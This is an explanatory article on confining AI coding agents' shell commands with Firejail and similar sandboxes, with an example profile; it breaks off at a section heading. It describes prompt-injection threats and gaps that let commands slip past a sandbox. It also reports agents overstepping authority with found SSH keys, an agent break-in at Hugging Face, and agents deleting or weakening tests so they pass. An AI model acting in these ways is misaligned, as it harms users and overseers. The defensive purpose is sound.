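# Sandboxing the shell commands of AI agents with Firejail and other wrappers, and the limits of operating-system isolation

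## How an agent runs a shell command, and what a sandbox is

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model act on a computer as well as answer questions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) borrows the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". For agents that write code or administer machines, the most powerful tool is usually the shell, the program that reads typed commands and starts the programs they name. These commands normally run with all the rights of the person who started the agent. One common safeguard runs each command through a sandbox launcher, such as Firejail on Linux, so that the operating system refuses whatever a written policy does not allow.

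Suppose a developer keeps the code for a web shop in a directory called `shop`, inside her home directory. One of the project's tests fails, and she asks a coding agent to fix it. Her home directory also contains `.ssh`, which holds her SSH keys, the files that prove her identity to remote machines. Unless a passphrase protects the keys, anyone with a copy can log in as her. The agent does not need them to fix the test, but by default every command it runs can read them.

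### From the model's text to a system call

The model only takes in text and produces text, and a program around it, the agent harness, runs the commands. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a final message. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

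In Codex the shell is one entry in that list of tools. It has a name, a one-line description, a required field for the command, and optional fields for the working directory and a time limit. In Bolin's worked example, the model requests the command that prints a project's README file. The harness runs it and returns the file's text, labelled with the same identifier as the request. The command is only text until the harness runs it, so it can do no harm before then. As Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026) write in *From model to agent*, the model "only proposes a tool call". They describe a hosted version in which OpenAI's servers run the command in a container. In the local version, the harness runs it on the developer's laptop. In both cases, a harness can inspect the command before it runs, ask the user about it, or start it under restrictions.

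Suppose the model proposes to run the tests. To start a program, the harness needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to disk, memory and network. A program's request to the kernel is called a system call. On Linux, starting a program takes two system calls. `fork` duplicates the calling process (a process is a running program) to create a child process, and `execve` replaces the program inside the child with another. The harness starts a shell this way, the shell starts the test runner, and the test runner may start a compiler, a small database or a script that came with a library. Each of these makes its own system calls to open files and network connections.

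All of them run as the developer. According to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)* page, every process carries numeric user and group identifiers, and a child receives copies of its parent's. `execve` also preserves the real user identifier and the group memberships. It can change the effective user identifier, which is how a setuid-root program gets administrator rights no matter who starts it. When a process opens a file, the kernel checks these numbers against the file's permissions. The kernel also uses them to decide which other processes it may send signals to, for instance to stop them.

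The permissions on a private key typically shut out every other user of the machine, but the test runner runs under the developer's own user ID, and the kernel has no record of whether she typed the command or a model generated it. An ordinary Linux process needs no special rights to open an outgoing connection, so a program that can read the key can usually also send it away. The test runner also inherits environment variables, named values that a process passes to its children, and these can include passwords and access tokens. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written by the company's team for attacking AI systems, lists `.ssh` among the major targets for theft and adds that the project directory itself often contains tokens, in files named `.env`.

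### What a sandbox is

A sandbox is an environment in which a program can reach only the resources that a stated policy grants. For agents, Pirch and colleagues propose a policy that limits the view of the file system, the network and the environment variables, and withholds credentials unless someone grants them explicitly. The developer's policy might let commands read the system's libraries, and read and write the workspace, the directory set aside for the agent's work (here `shop`). It might deny access to the network and the rest of her home directory.

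The sandbox only removes inherited rights. A command still runs as the developer, but a system call has to pass the sandbox's policy as well as the ordinary permission check. If a script started during the test run tries to open the private key, the call fails with an error, and the harness passes whatever the script prints about the error to the model as text.

Codex also describes the sandbox in the prompt, Bolin explains, including which folders are writable and when to ask the user's permission. This description may spare the model some futile attempts, but it doesn't enforce the policy. Pirch and colleagues found that OpenClaw and similar agents, which are open-source assistants with access to their users' files, accounts and shell, rely on instructions as if they were enforced policies. Security guidance in these agents' instruction files works only as far as the model follows it, and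 later text can override it. In all four agents they examined, the code that controls file access runs at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. They excluded coding agents because, they say, those run in more tightly controlled environments, so the result can't be applied directly to Codex. But the principle they take from operating systems, that a protection should hold whatever the user does, applies to Codex too, with the model in the role of the user.

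NVIDIA's reason for putting the restriction in the kernel is that the harness can check the text of a command before it starts but cannot see the processes that the command then creates. A command to run the tests has the same text whatever the test code does. A restriction in the kernel applies to the system calls of the test runner and all its descendant processes.

The sandbox applies only to shell commands, however. Codex, for example, sandboxes its shell tool but not tools from MCP servers, which are separate programs that offer an agent extra functions through a shared protocol. Those tools must enforce their own limits. If the developer has connected a tool that reads any file on request, the model can use that tool to read the key, and the sandbox around the shell won't prevent it.

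### Chroot, namespaces and seccomp filters

`chroot`, which dates from 1979, is the oldest of the Unix mechanisms behind today's sandboxes. It changes the root directory, where absolute path names begin, for one process and its children. If the test runner's root is `shop`, the path that other processes use to reach `.ssh` doesn't work for it. Administrators long used `chroot` to build "jails" for server programs, although the Linux manual's *chroot(2)* page says that the call changes one ingredient in path name lookup "and does nothing else", and that it isn't intended for security. Files that the process had already opened stay open, and its working directory can lie outside the new root, so it can still reach files that no path from the new root leads to. `chroot` also doesn't restrict access to the network or to other processes on the machine.

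Linux namespaces extend the idea from path names to most of the resources that processes on a machine share. A namespace gives the processes inside it what appears to be their own instance of a global resource. The Linux manual's *namespaces(7)* page lists eight types, including those for mounted file systems, process numbers, network devices and ports, and user identifiers. For the developer's test run, a launcher could create a mount namespace that contains `shop` and the system libraries but no `.ssh`, and a network namespace with no link to the outside. A new process namespace would prevent the test code from seeing, and therefore from stopping, her browser or the agent harness. Creating most types requires administrator privilege, but since Linux 3.8 any user may create a user namespace, and a process inside it can then create the other types. Launchers therefore either start with administrator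 rights or rely on user namespaces.

A namespace limits which resources a process can see, while a seccomp filter limits which system calls (requests for kernel services) it can make. The filter is a small program that the kernel runs before carrying out each system call. Based on the call's number and arguments, the filter determines whether the kernel allows the call, makes it fail with an error, kills the process, or refers the decision to a supervising program. If several filters apply, the kernel uses the strictest result. Child processes inherit the filter. Before an unprivileged process can install a filter, it must give up the ability to gain privileges through the programs it starts.

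A seccomp filter cannot follow pointers. When a program opens a file, the filter receives only the memory address of the path name, so it cannot distinguish the failing test from the private key and can only allow or forbid opening files altogether. The designers accepted this limit because memory can change between a check and its use, a weakness common in earlier tools that intercepted system calls. The Linux kernel documentation's page *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and presents it as a tool for people who build sandboxes. Filtering is useful because most programs never use a large part of the system calls open to them, and any of those calls may contain a bug. A launcher can therefore hide `.ssh` with a mount namespace and use a seccomp filter to block requests that no test run needs, such as loading new code into the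 kernel.

### Three reasons to confine an agent

The developer might want a sandbox because the model could make a mistake, be steered by somebody else's text, or pursue her task by means nobody authorized. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, divides the causes of dangerous agent actions in much the same way, with a fourth category for a model that pursues its own goal.

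An agent's mistakes are the mildest test of a sandbox. Anthropic's examples are an agent that mistakes a shared resource for one reserved for testing, or someone else's branch of the code for its own. If an agent tries to delete old test data but gets the path wrong, its command could delete files across the home directory. A sandbox that refuses writes outside `shop` would stop it. Even a rough policy works well against mistakes, because the agent isn't looking for gaps in the policy and a mistake does damage only if it happens to fall in one. But the sandbox doesn't protect anything the policy allows the agent to change. If the test settings point to a database that the whole company uses, and the policy allows that connection, a command that empties the database will go through.

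Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or tool result that steers the model into actions its user did not ask for. It is possible because the model receives instructions and data in one stream, so the README that the harness prints ends up in the same prompt as the developer's request. NVIDIA lists malicious repositories, pull requests, project histories and agent instruction files as carriers. In the example, the injection could be a comment in a library's source code claiming that the tests need a copy of the user's keys on some server. The attacker has chosen the harmful action in advance, perhaps with the sandbox in mind. Pirch and colleagues assume an attacker who has read the agent's source code and knows its default settings and file locations, which seems prudent for open-source agents. Such an attacker needs only one readable secret and one way to send it out. A policy that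 hides `.ssh` but leaves the network open would prevent harm from most mistakes, but an attacker could still steal the tokens in the `.env` file. Each permission therefore has to be safe even when an attacker is directing the agent.

The remaining case, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour, needs no attacker. According to a summary of Anthropic's post by the website gu-log (2026), the agent understands the user's goal but goes beyond what she authorized, such as by using a credential it finds or deleting something that seemed to be in the way. For example, the developer's test might fail because a remote test server runs outdated software. The agent comes across her SSH key, logs in and updates the server, and the test passes. There was no hostile text to filter out, and the task succeeded. This behaviour is hard for a sandbox to contain because the agent works in a loop. Each refusal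 returns to the model as an error message, the next command can try another route, and a turn has room for hundreds of commands. Such a search may find a gap that no mistake would hit and no attacker had noticed. This happened on a large scale in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills.

The ranking is rough, because an injected instruction can also start a capable model searching, and then the second case is as demanding as the third. The two cases differ more in which other defenses help. Screening untrusted text works against injection but not against an agent acting on its user's own request.

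Developers of these systems weigh the cases differently. NVIDIA calls indirect prompt injection the primary threat and leaves users responsible for inaccurate output. Anthropic tuned its classifier, a model that judges proposed actions before they run, to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, because it had seen both in internal testing. It wrote in the same post that it did not currently see models with goals of their own in practice. Pirch and colleagues treat the model as completely untrusted and doubt that anyone will make models resistant to manipulation in the foreseeable future.

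A sandbox can protect the key without anyone knowing the model's reasons, because the kernel applies the same rules to a system call whether a mistake, a planted comment or excessive zeal led to it. The rules also apply regardless of motive inside the workspace. An agent can delete a failing test instead of fixing the fault, because the policy allows it to write to files in `shop`.

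## What a wrapper prefix guarantees

The developer can apply such a policy to her agent's commands by having the harness start each one through a sandbox launcher. The launcher's name and options go in front of the command, hence the term wrapper prefix. The open-source personal assistant zeptoclaw, written in Rust, does this with Firejail in code short enough to follow line by line.

### From the prefix to the last child process

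Suppose the model proposes `npm test > results.txt; npm run clean`. This runs the web shop's tests, saves their output in a file and then runs the project's own clean-up script. With a profile and one extra option configured, zeptoclaw would turn it into this call:

```
firejail --profile=shop.profile --net=none -- sh -c "npm test > results.txt; npm run clean"
```

The harness starts Firejail directly with a list of separate arguments instead of typing this line into a shell. The last argument is the model's whole command, however many programs it names. The quotation marks above only show where that argument begins and ends.

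Firejail is a setuid-root program, so it has administrator rights while it builds the sandbox. It reads its options up to the `--`, treats nothing after that as an option, and then creates the namespaces. According to the Firejail manual, it creates new mount, process and hostname namespaces even when called without options. Here `--net=none` adds a network namespace with no connection to the outside, and the profile may add a seccomp filter and further limits. Firejail also closes any files the harness had open, apart from standard input, output and error, because they would otherwise stay usable inside the sandbox, as they do after `chroot`.

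Firejail starts `sh` only at this point, with the developer's ordinary rights. The shell parses the string into two commands and starts `npm` for each. Each new process inherits its parent's namespaces and seccomp filters, and `execve` changes neither, so the restrictions apply to every program that the tests start.

The restrictions also outlast the command. If the tests leave a server running in the background, Firejail by default keeps the sandbox running until the server exits. zeptoclaw runs the next command in a new sandbox whose process namespace doesn't contain the old server, so the model can't stop the server with an ordinary `kill`.

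### Why the shell belongs inside

A simpler harness might put `firejail` in front of the model's text and pass the result to a shell. That shell would run outside the sandbox and interpret the line before Firejail started. It would split `npm test; npm run clean` at the semicolon, run `npm test` under Firejail, and then run `npm run clean` without the prefix. The clean-up script, which an attacker might have edited, would run with all the developer's permissions. The operators `&&`, `||` and `|` divide a line in the same way.

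Even the first half would be only partly confined. The outer shell would open `results.txt` itself and pass it on as standard output, one of the three files that Firejail leaves open. If the model had named a file elsewhere in the home directory, the shell would have overwritten it, with no profile to restrict it. The outer shell also runs any command embedded in the line as `$(...)`, because it needs the output to complete the line. In zeptoclaw's version, all these symbols are plain characters until a shell inside the sandbox interprets them.

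gloamy, another open-source agent written in Rust, leaves this decision to the calling code. Its wrapper puts Firejail and nine fixed options in front of whatever program and arguments it receives. If the caller supplies `sh -c` and the model's complete text, the shell is inside the sandbox. If the caller splits up a compound command and wraps only one of the parts, the other parts run unconfined. Anyone reviewing such a harness has to read the caller as well as the wrapper.

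### The narrow guarantee and the wider claim

With the whole shell inside, the prefix gives a narrow guarantee: no process started through the prefix can directly reach what the profile refuses.

The word "directly" is there because a confined process may be able to act through an unconfined one. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the guide to Claude Code's built-in sandbox, gives the example of Docker, a service that runs containers. A command that can reach Docker's control socket effectively has access to the host system, because the service runs outside the sandbox with its own permissions.

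Four premises connect the guarantee to the developer's files:

- Everything the agent runs goes through the prefix.
- The profile expresses what its author meant.
- The harness never skips the launch.
- The kernel and the launcher work correctly.

The literal guarantee depends only on a working kernel and launcher, and a flaw in either can void it. But the developer wants to conclude that her agent can't read her SSH key, and that conclusion depends on everything on the list.

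Both harnesses show how easily a profile can fail to do what its author intended. When nobody has configured a profile, zeptoclaw passes `--noprofile`. According to the Firejail manual, the resulting sandbox makes the main system directories read-only but leaves `/home` and `/tmp` writable and network access unchanged. The guarantee still holds, but this sandbox blocks so little that the test code can read the key and send it away. One of gloamy's nine options is `--nowheel`, with a comment that it removes input devices. The manual lists no such option; the one for input devices is `--noinput`. gloamy's automated tests pass anyway, because they check only that the option appears on the command line, not what Firejail does with it.

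People usually expect a sandbox to prevent any harm outside the workspace, which is more than the narrow guarantee. This wider claim also requires that the channels the policy permits are harmless and that no person or program outside the sandbox later trusts what the sandbox produced.

The developer's policy might allow connections to a code-hosting site so that the tests can download a library. If the site also accepts uploads, a command can send it the tokens from the `.env` file. A command might also add a line to a build script in `shop`, which the developer runs the next morning from her own terminal with her full permissions. Neither command does anything the profile forbids, so stronger isolation wouldn't have helped. Anthropic gives the same two warnings for every form of isolation it describes for Claude Code, including virtual machines: an agent with network access can leak what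 it can read, and an agent that can write to the project directory can change the code there.

### What runs without the prefix

Claude Code is a good test of the premise that everything the agent runs goes through the prefix, because Anthropic documents the exceptions. Its built-in sandbox uses bubblewrap, a small namespace-based launcher, on Linux and Seatbelt, the macOS kernel's sandbox, on Macs. Like a Firejail prefix, it wraps each shell command and its child processes. This includes shell commands run by subagents, the helper sessions to which the main agent can delegate work.

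The tools for reading and editing files run outside the sandbox, in the Claude Code process, where the harness's own permission rules limit them. This gap is smaller than it may look, because a file tool takes a path and does one thing with it and, as Anthropic points out, doesn't start arbitrary code. The harness can therefore judge the request from its text alone. But the protection depends on the developer putting the right rule in the right place. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read nearly the whole computer by default, including `.ssh`, and Anthropic advises users to add such directories to a setting called `denyRead`. That setting applies only to shell commands and their child processes. A permission rule that denies `Read` for the same directory blocks the file tool, and Claude Code copies the rule into the sandbox's configuration, so it blocks shell commands too. A developer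 who wants to protect her key from both should therefore use the permission rule.

Tool servers and hooks are a larger gap. As with Codex, MCP servers run on the host, outside the shell sandbox. So do hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points in a session, such as after each edit. Both can run any code. Suppose the developer's hook runs a formatter stored in `shop` on every edited file. A sandboxed command can change the formatter because it can write to the workspace, and after the next edit the hook runs the changed version outside the sandbox.

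Some shell commands also run outside the sandbox because they don't work under its restrictions. Anthropic tells users to put `docker` on a list of excluded commands, and suggests the same on macOS for `gh`, `gcloud` and `terraform` if they fail to verify encrypted connections. These programs control containers, GitHub repositories, Google Cloud accounts and whole server installations, so the exceptions include some of the most powerful commands a developer has. An organisation can switch the sandbox on for all its developers, but it can't stop them from adding commands to this list.

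Because the sandbox covers only shell commands, Anthropic calls it "not sufficient for fully unattended runs" and recommends isolating the whole agent for those. One way to do this is with Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate program, still in research preview, that applies the same bubblewrap or Seatbelt isolation to an entire process. If the developer launches Claude Code through the runtime, the file tools, hooks and local tool servers start inside the sandbox along with the shell and inherit its restrictions, as a test runner's child processes do.

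Wrapping the whole agent requires a looser policy than wrapping each command, because every command gets the permissions the agent needs. A test run may need no network at all, but the agent has to reach the model's servers and, for many users, two sign-in domains. It also has to write to a temporary directory and to its own configuration in `~/.claude`. Write access to the configuration directory is the most worrying of these permissions. Anthropic warns that a session able to write to the wrong files there can leave behind hooks or tool servers that run unsandboxed at the next launch, and it tells users to deny those paths one by one. A per-command sandbox doesn't need to grant commands that access.

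Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, and NemoClaw, which runs the whole OpenClaw agent in a container. They regard sandboxing as "only effective if all relevant effects are mediated", and judged that NemoClaw mitigates most of their concerns about ways around a sandbox. Five of their sixteen attacks targeted the boundary between the agent's tools and the host: overwriting the agent's code, changing its configuration, and extracting its system prompt, environment variables and stored credentials. All five succeeded against OpenClaw, but only the extraction of the system prompt succeeded against NemoClaw.

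Over all sixteen attacks, though, eleven succeeded against NemoClaw and seven against IronClaw, which confines individual tools. The comparison is rough because Pirch and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three attempts, and four of the attacks didn't apply to IronClaw, partly because it has fewer features. NemoClaw failed all five tests of separation between users and between skills (add-on packages of instructions and tools), such as whether one user could read another's data. In these tests, the attacker and the target were both inside the boundary around the agent, so the boundary didn't protect the target.

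The developer can run the agent inside a container or virtual machine and each command inside a tighter sandbox, though both then have to launch successfully. This seems the best arrangement for a coding agent that works without supervision, because the outer boundary contains the hooks and tool servers, and the inner one keeps the test code from running with the agent's own permissions.

### When the sandbox cannot start

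A safeguard fails closed if its failure stops the action it was meant to protect, and fails open if the action goes ahead unprotected. Claude Code's per-command sandbox fails open by default, so we can't assume that the harness always launches the sandbox unless someone has changed that setting.

Claude Code's sandbox can be unavailable for ordinary reasons. On Linux it needs two packages that may be missing, bubblewrap and a network relay called socat. The default security policy in Ubuntu 24.04 and later stops bubblewrap from creating the user namespaces it needs. Native Windows isn't supported. In such cases, according to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's guide, Claude Code "shows a warning and runs commands without sandboxing". The July 2026 version keeps this default, but its description of the fallback no longer mentions a warning. In both versions, setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable`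 to `true` makes Claude Code exit at startup instead. Anthropic says the setting is for managed deployments that require sandboxing as a security gate.

There is a case for failing open by default, because failing closed would lock out people whose machines can't run the sandbox, and a developer at the keyboard may still have the ordinary permission prompts. An unattended agent with its prompts switched off lacks that protection, and nobody is there to read a warning. Anyone who relies on the sandbox for such runs should change the setting.

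A sandbox can also start with a part missing. In Claude Code on Linux, the seccomp filter is optional, and without it the sandbox doesn't block Unix sockets, the local connections that programs use to reach services such as Docker. Even with a working sandbox, if the restrictions cause a command to fail, the model may retry it outside the sandbox with the user's approval, unless the settings disable such retries.

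Anthropic's sandbox runtime will not start if its settings file exists but is empty, unreadable or invalid. If the default file is absent, the runtime starts with a built-in policy that blocks the network and allows writes only to a few paths. This fallback is safe in most respects, but it omits any read restrictions the developer thought she had set. Anthropic warns users that a clean start does not prove their settings loaded.

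In the two Rust harnesses, the wrapper code fails closed. If zeptoclaw is compiled without Firejail support, its Firejail module returns an error and runs nothing. gloamy won't create its Firejail wrapper if Firejail isn't installed. In both cases, the calling code receives the error and can either report it to the user or retry the command without a sandbox, in which case the harness as a whole would fail open.

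Firejail itself can fail open when one sandbox starts inside another. In the LinuxQuestions.org thread *run firejail and proxychains at the same time*, a user posted output in which Firejail detected an existing sandbox and printed a message that the browser would run "without any additional sandboxing feature". That may be harmless if the browser is already in a suitable sandbox. But if an agent had a loose outer boundary and a strict profile for each command, the strict profile would never take effect, while every command would appear to work normally. The only sign would be a line of output, which gloamy suppresses by starting Firejail with `--quiet`.

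A harness can guard against all these silent failures by testing the restrictions before it gives the model a shell. It places a dummy file where the profile forbids reading, tries to read it through the same prefix the agent's commands will use, and stops if the read succeeds.

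## What a Firejail profile restricts

The prefix enforces only the restrictions in the profile. Firejail's developers wrote its bundled profiles for desktop programs. On their usage page, they describe Firejail as a "volunteer weekend project" with default configurations for over 1,000 desktop applications, and as a consumer product rather than an enterprise one. The Firejail home page lists home users and Linux beginners as the target market.

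Two machines may treat the same Firejail profile differently because Debian's stable release still ships version 0.9.74, while its testing branch has 0.9.82.2. The developer netblue30 usually publishes the releases, but two other contributors, kmk3 and SkewedZeppelin, published version 0.9.76 in July 2025. According to their release note (Firejail, 2025), a change in the Xorg display system had broken many graphical programs under 0.9.74, and they hadn't been able to reach netblue30 for over a month.

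A profile can list the directories a browser uses because they are fairly predictable. A model's next shell command could be almost anything, so a profile written for one desktop program suits an agent poorly. But the developer knows what her project needs and can write a profile for that.

### The settings and the kernel features behind them

A profile is a text file with one setting per line. Most settings also exist as command-line options, so `net none` in a profile does the same as running `firejail --net=none`.

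The file settings work through the mount namespace that Firejail creates for every sandbox. `blacklist` makes a file or directory inaccessible, although its name stays visible. If the developer uses `whitelist` on `shop`, Firejail mounts an empty temporary file system over her home directory and makes only the real `shop` appear in it. Changes inside `shop` persist, but anything a command writes elsewhere in the home directory disappears when the sandbox closes. `read-only` leaves a path readable but blocks changes to it.

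Settings that begin with `private` replace whole directories. `private` gives the command an empty home directory, `private-tmp` gives it an empty `/tmp`, and `private-dev` builds a new `/dev` with a short list of devices. These replacements still keep some things that desktop programs use. For example, `private-tmp` keeps the sockets for sound and the X11 display. According to ArchWiki's *Firejail*, a guide by users of the Arch Linux distribution, any program on an Xorg display can listen to all keyboard input and record the screen. An agent's test run doesn't need access to the display, and `x11 none` removes it.

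The separate process list needs no setting, because Firejail always creates a new process namespace. But processes that can't see each other may still exchange messages. Desktop programs use D-Bus to send requests to services, some of which can start other programs. According to the documentation of ai-jail, a wrapper that runs coding agents under bubblewrap on Linux, an agent with access to the user's service manager could use it to start something outside the sandbox. In Firejail, `dbus-user none` and `dbus-system none` block access to the usual D-Bus sockets.

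Linux divides the administrator's power into units called capabilities, such as the right to load kernel modules. `caps.drop all` removes them all. The developer's processes normally have none, so this matters mainly for programs that would gain some when they start. `nonewprivs` blocks that gain, so `sudo` can still start but doesn't get administrator rights. `noroot` creates a user namespace in which only the developer's account exists. `nogroups` drops the developer's membership of additional groups, which on many machines include one that gives access to Docker's control socket.

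`seccomp` installs a filter that blocks a default list of system calls, including those that mount file systems, load kernel modules and read another process's memory. A blocked call fails with an error. Versions before 0.9.63 killed the process instead, and the developers concede in the Firejail manual that returning an error slightly weakens the sandbox against an intruder. `seccomp.keep` allows only listed calls, so the developer has to know every call that Node.js, which runs her tests, might make. `restrict-namespaces` adds a filter that blocks the creation of further namespaces.

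With `net none`, the sandbox has only its own loopback interface, so the tests can still reach a server they started themselves. `net eth0` connects the sandbox to the real network under a separate address. `netfilter` adds a firewall, but it has no effect if the sandbox shares the machine's own network. The default firewall rejects incoming connections and allows nearly all outgoing ones, which suits a browser but doesn't stop a command from sending out a stolen token. The developer can supply stricter rules based on addresses and ports, but filtering by domain name requires a proxy.

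The remaining settings limit resources. `rlimit-cpu` caps processor time, but separately for each process, so a script that keeps starting new processes can use far more in total. `rlimit-fsize` likewise caps the size of each file, not the total a command writes. `timeout` kills the whole sandbox after a set time, which makes it easier to reason about.

### How Firejail picks a profile

If the harness names a profile with `--profile`, Firejail loads it. Otherwise, Firejail looks for a profile matching the name of the program it is about to start, first in `~/.config/firejail` and then in `/etc/firejail`. If it finds none, Firejail uses `default.profile` for ordinary users.

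This search doesn't work well for agents. The program behind the prefix is always `sh`, so Firejail would ignore a profile for `npm` even when the model's command is `npm test`. Unless somebody has written a profile for `sh`, the command gets the default profile.

The manual describes the default profile as "quite restrictive". In one example, a shell under this profile can't run `nc`, a small tool for opening network connections. According to ArchWiki, an unfamiliar program may not work until the user writes a looser profile. Because the default profile is written for unknown programs, it doesn't specify which directory is the workspace and so can't confine the agent to `shop`. At best it hides files that its maintainers thought sensitive. The developer can print the list of these files with `--debug-blacklists`.

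The manual suggests `--noprofile` for programs that fail under the default profile. A desktop user who trusts the program loses little by using it, but an agent then runs in the nearly unrestricted sandbox that zeptoclaw falls back on.

Command-line options can also undo parts of a profile. For example, `--ignore=seccomp` removes the system-call filter, and `--ignore` can remove most other settings too. If a setting appears twice with different values, the outcome depends on the setting. The model can't add such options if the harness places `--` before the command, but whoever configures the harness can.

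Included files can change a profile too. Firejail's supplied profiles begin by including `.local` files, where users put their own changes. In ArchWiki's example, `globals.local` turns the network off for every program, but `curl.local` contains `ignore net`. Firejail reads `curl.local` first, so `curl` still has network access. A reviewer therefore needs to see the full command line and every included file. A self-contained profile for an agent is easier to check.

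The zeptoclaw call in the previous section used `--profile=shop.profile`, which needs changing for current versions. According to the release notes for 0.9.80, Firejail now requires a full or relative path, and a bare file name has security implications. The developers don't explain these there, but the older manual for 0.9.74 suggests one. If a file with the given name exists, Firejail uses it without searching the profile directories. A bare name is therefore safe only if nobody hostile can write to the directory where Firejail starts. An agent's commands start in `shop` and can write there. Using the full path of a file outside the workspace avoids this problem.

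### A profile for the web shop

Suppose Node.js is installed under `/usr`. The developer could save the following as `/etc/firejail/shop.profile`, where only an administrator can change it, and have the harness pass that full path.

```
# Commands that an agent runs for the web shop

# Files: show only the workspace in the home directory,
# and hide the tokens inside it
whitelist ${HOME}/shop
blacklist ${HOME}/shop/.env
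disable-mnt
private-tmp
private-dev

# Local services: no display, message bus or key agent
blacklist ${RUNUSER}
dbus-system none
dbus-user none
x11 none

# Privileges and system calls
caps.drop all
nogroups
nonewprivs
noroot
restrict-namespaces
seccomp

# Network: loopback only
net none

# End with the shell, and return the shell's exit status
deterministic-exit-code
deterministic-shutdown
timeout 00:20:00
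```

`disable-mnt` hides the directories where Linux usually mounts other disks. `${RUNUSER}` stands for a directory that holds the sockets of the user's running services. These services often include an SSH agent, which keeps unlocked keys in memory and signs with them on request. A command with access to the agent's socket could use the developer's key without reading the key file.

The two `deterministic` lines matter more for an agent than for a desktop program. By default, Firejail returns the exit status of the last process to finish. If the tests fail but leave behind a helper process that later ends normally, the harness could report success to the model. With these lines, Firejail returns the shell's exit status and shuts the sandbox down when the shell ends.

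Here is what five typical commands would do under this profile:

| The agent's command | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Works, if they need only files in `shop` and servers they start themselves | `/usr` is readable, `shop` is writable, and the sandbox has a loopback interface |
| Read the SSH key | Fails because the file doesn't exist | The home directory contains only `shop` |
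| Install a package | Fails | npm can't reach its registry; `sudo` can't gain administrator rights, and `/usr` is read-only |
| Leave a server running in the background | Firejail stops the server when the shell ends | `deterministic-shutdown` |
| Delete the project | Succeeds | `shop` is writable |

If the tests read settings from `.env`, they will fail, this time with a "permission denied" error, because Firejail blocks access to a blacklisted file but leaves its name visible. The developer can give the tests a separate file with dummy values. She could write a second profile that allows network access for installing packages. npm packages can run their own scripts during installation, so that profile should hide at least as much as this one.

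Stopping the background server does the agent little harm. Every sandbox with `net none` has its own loopback interface, so the next command couldn't have connected to the server anyway. If the tests need a running server, one command has to start both the server and the tests.

### Harm inside the workspace

The deletion succeeds because a profile limits where a command acts, regardless of whether the action is wise. The project's clean-up script deletes old build files with the same system calls that would delete the source code. The kernel checks that the sandbox leaves the location writable and that the developer's account may change the directories containing the files, but it doesn't check whether she still wants the files.

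The `shop` directory normally contains `.git`, which holds the project's history, so a command that deletes the workspace also deletes every version that she hasn't copied to another machine. An agent could also do smaller damage that may take longer to notice, such as overwriting an afternoon of uncommitted work or weakening a check in the payment code so that a test passes. Stricter settings for the network, privileges or system calls wouldn't prevent any of this.

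The developer can enforce some of her wishes with rules about file paths. The line `read-only ${HOME}/shop/tests` would keep the agent from deleting the failing test, but the agent could still edit `package.json`, which determines what `npm test` runs, to leave that test out. ai-jail's documentation suggests mounting `.git` read-only inside a writable project, and Firejail can do the same. This protects the history but also prevents the agent from committing its work.

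Some files have to stay writable, or the agent can't do its job. To recover from a bad change to those files, the developer needs a copy that the agent's commands can't reach.

### Hiding listed paths or granting them

The profile protects secrets with both an allowlist and a denylist. `whitelist` hides everything in the home directory except the paths the developer names, so a new secret outside those paths is hidden automatically. `blacklist` blocks only the paths the developer lists, so on its own it leaves a new secret elsewhere accessible until the developer adds its path.

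Suppose the developer installs a deployment tool that stores an access token in a new directory, `~/.deploy`. A denylist written last month might cover `~/.ssh` and a few other well-known places, but not `~/.deploy`. Every command the agent runs can now read the token, and since nothing fails, nobody has a reason to look at the profile. The allowlist hides the token from the start, without any action by the developer.

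A denylist can also block a file but miss a second copy of it. ArchWiki gives the example of a snapshot, a saved state of the whole file system. A profile may block `.ssh` in the home directory but leave an old copy readable in a snapshot under `/mnt`. According to ArchWiki, most of Firejail's supplied profiles still rely heavily on denylists, although the developers are gradually moving to allowlists.

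An allowlist does not protect secrets inside the directories it grants. If the deployment tool writes its token to `shop/.env.production`, the agent can read it, because the profile grants all of `shop` and blocks only `.env` by name. A pattern such as `.env*` would block more files, but Firejail matches patterns only when the sandbox starts, so a file that appears later is accessible even if its name matches. If each command is run with a Firejail prefix, the new file stays readable only until the next command, when Firejail matches the pattern again. ai-jail also matches its patterns at the start, but it wraps a whole agent session, so a secret created during the session could stay readable until the session ends. It is safer to keep real secrets out of the workspace.

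Whitelisting `shop` restricts only the developer's home directory. The command can still read whatever her account can read in other top-level directories, such as `/srv` and `/opt`. If a new backup job puts a readable copy of her home directory in `/srv`, the SSH key is exposed again, and `disable-mnt` doesn't help because it covers only the usual places for mounted disks. Outside the home directory, the profile above is a denylist, so she would have to add a line for `/srv`.

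ai-jail's default policy is a mixture as well. It starts from an empty home directory and never mounts `.ssh`, `.aws` or several other sensitive directories. But most tools keep their settings in directories whose names begin with a dot, and ai-jail adds these automatically, read-only unless its lists provide otherwise. The new `.deploy` directory would be among them. ai-jail also grants write access to `.config`, where many programs keep login tokens, and hides only a few of its subdirectories. This keeps agents logged in and their tools working. It also means that a user with an unusual tool has to hide that tool's directory herself, as with any denylist.

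Firejail can also filter system calls with either a denylist or an allowlist. Its default filter is a denylist, so a call that a newer kernel introduces is allowed until somebody adds it to the list. The manual notes that an older build of Firejail may not recognise newer calls at all, which is a reason to be wary of running a distribution's old package on a new kernel. The risk with an allowlist is that it breaks Node.js after an update. For files in the home directory, an allowlist seems clearly better for an agent, because it is easier to list the few files a project needs than every file that might hold a secret. The case for an allowlist is weaker for system calls because few developers know which calls their tools make.

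### What tight profiles break

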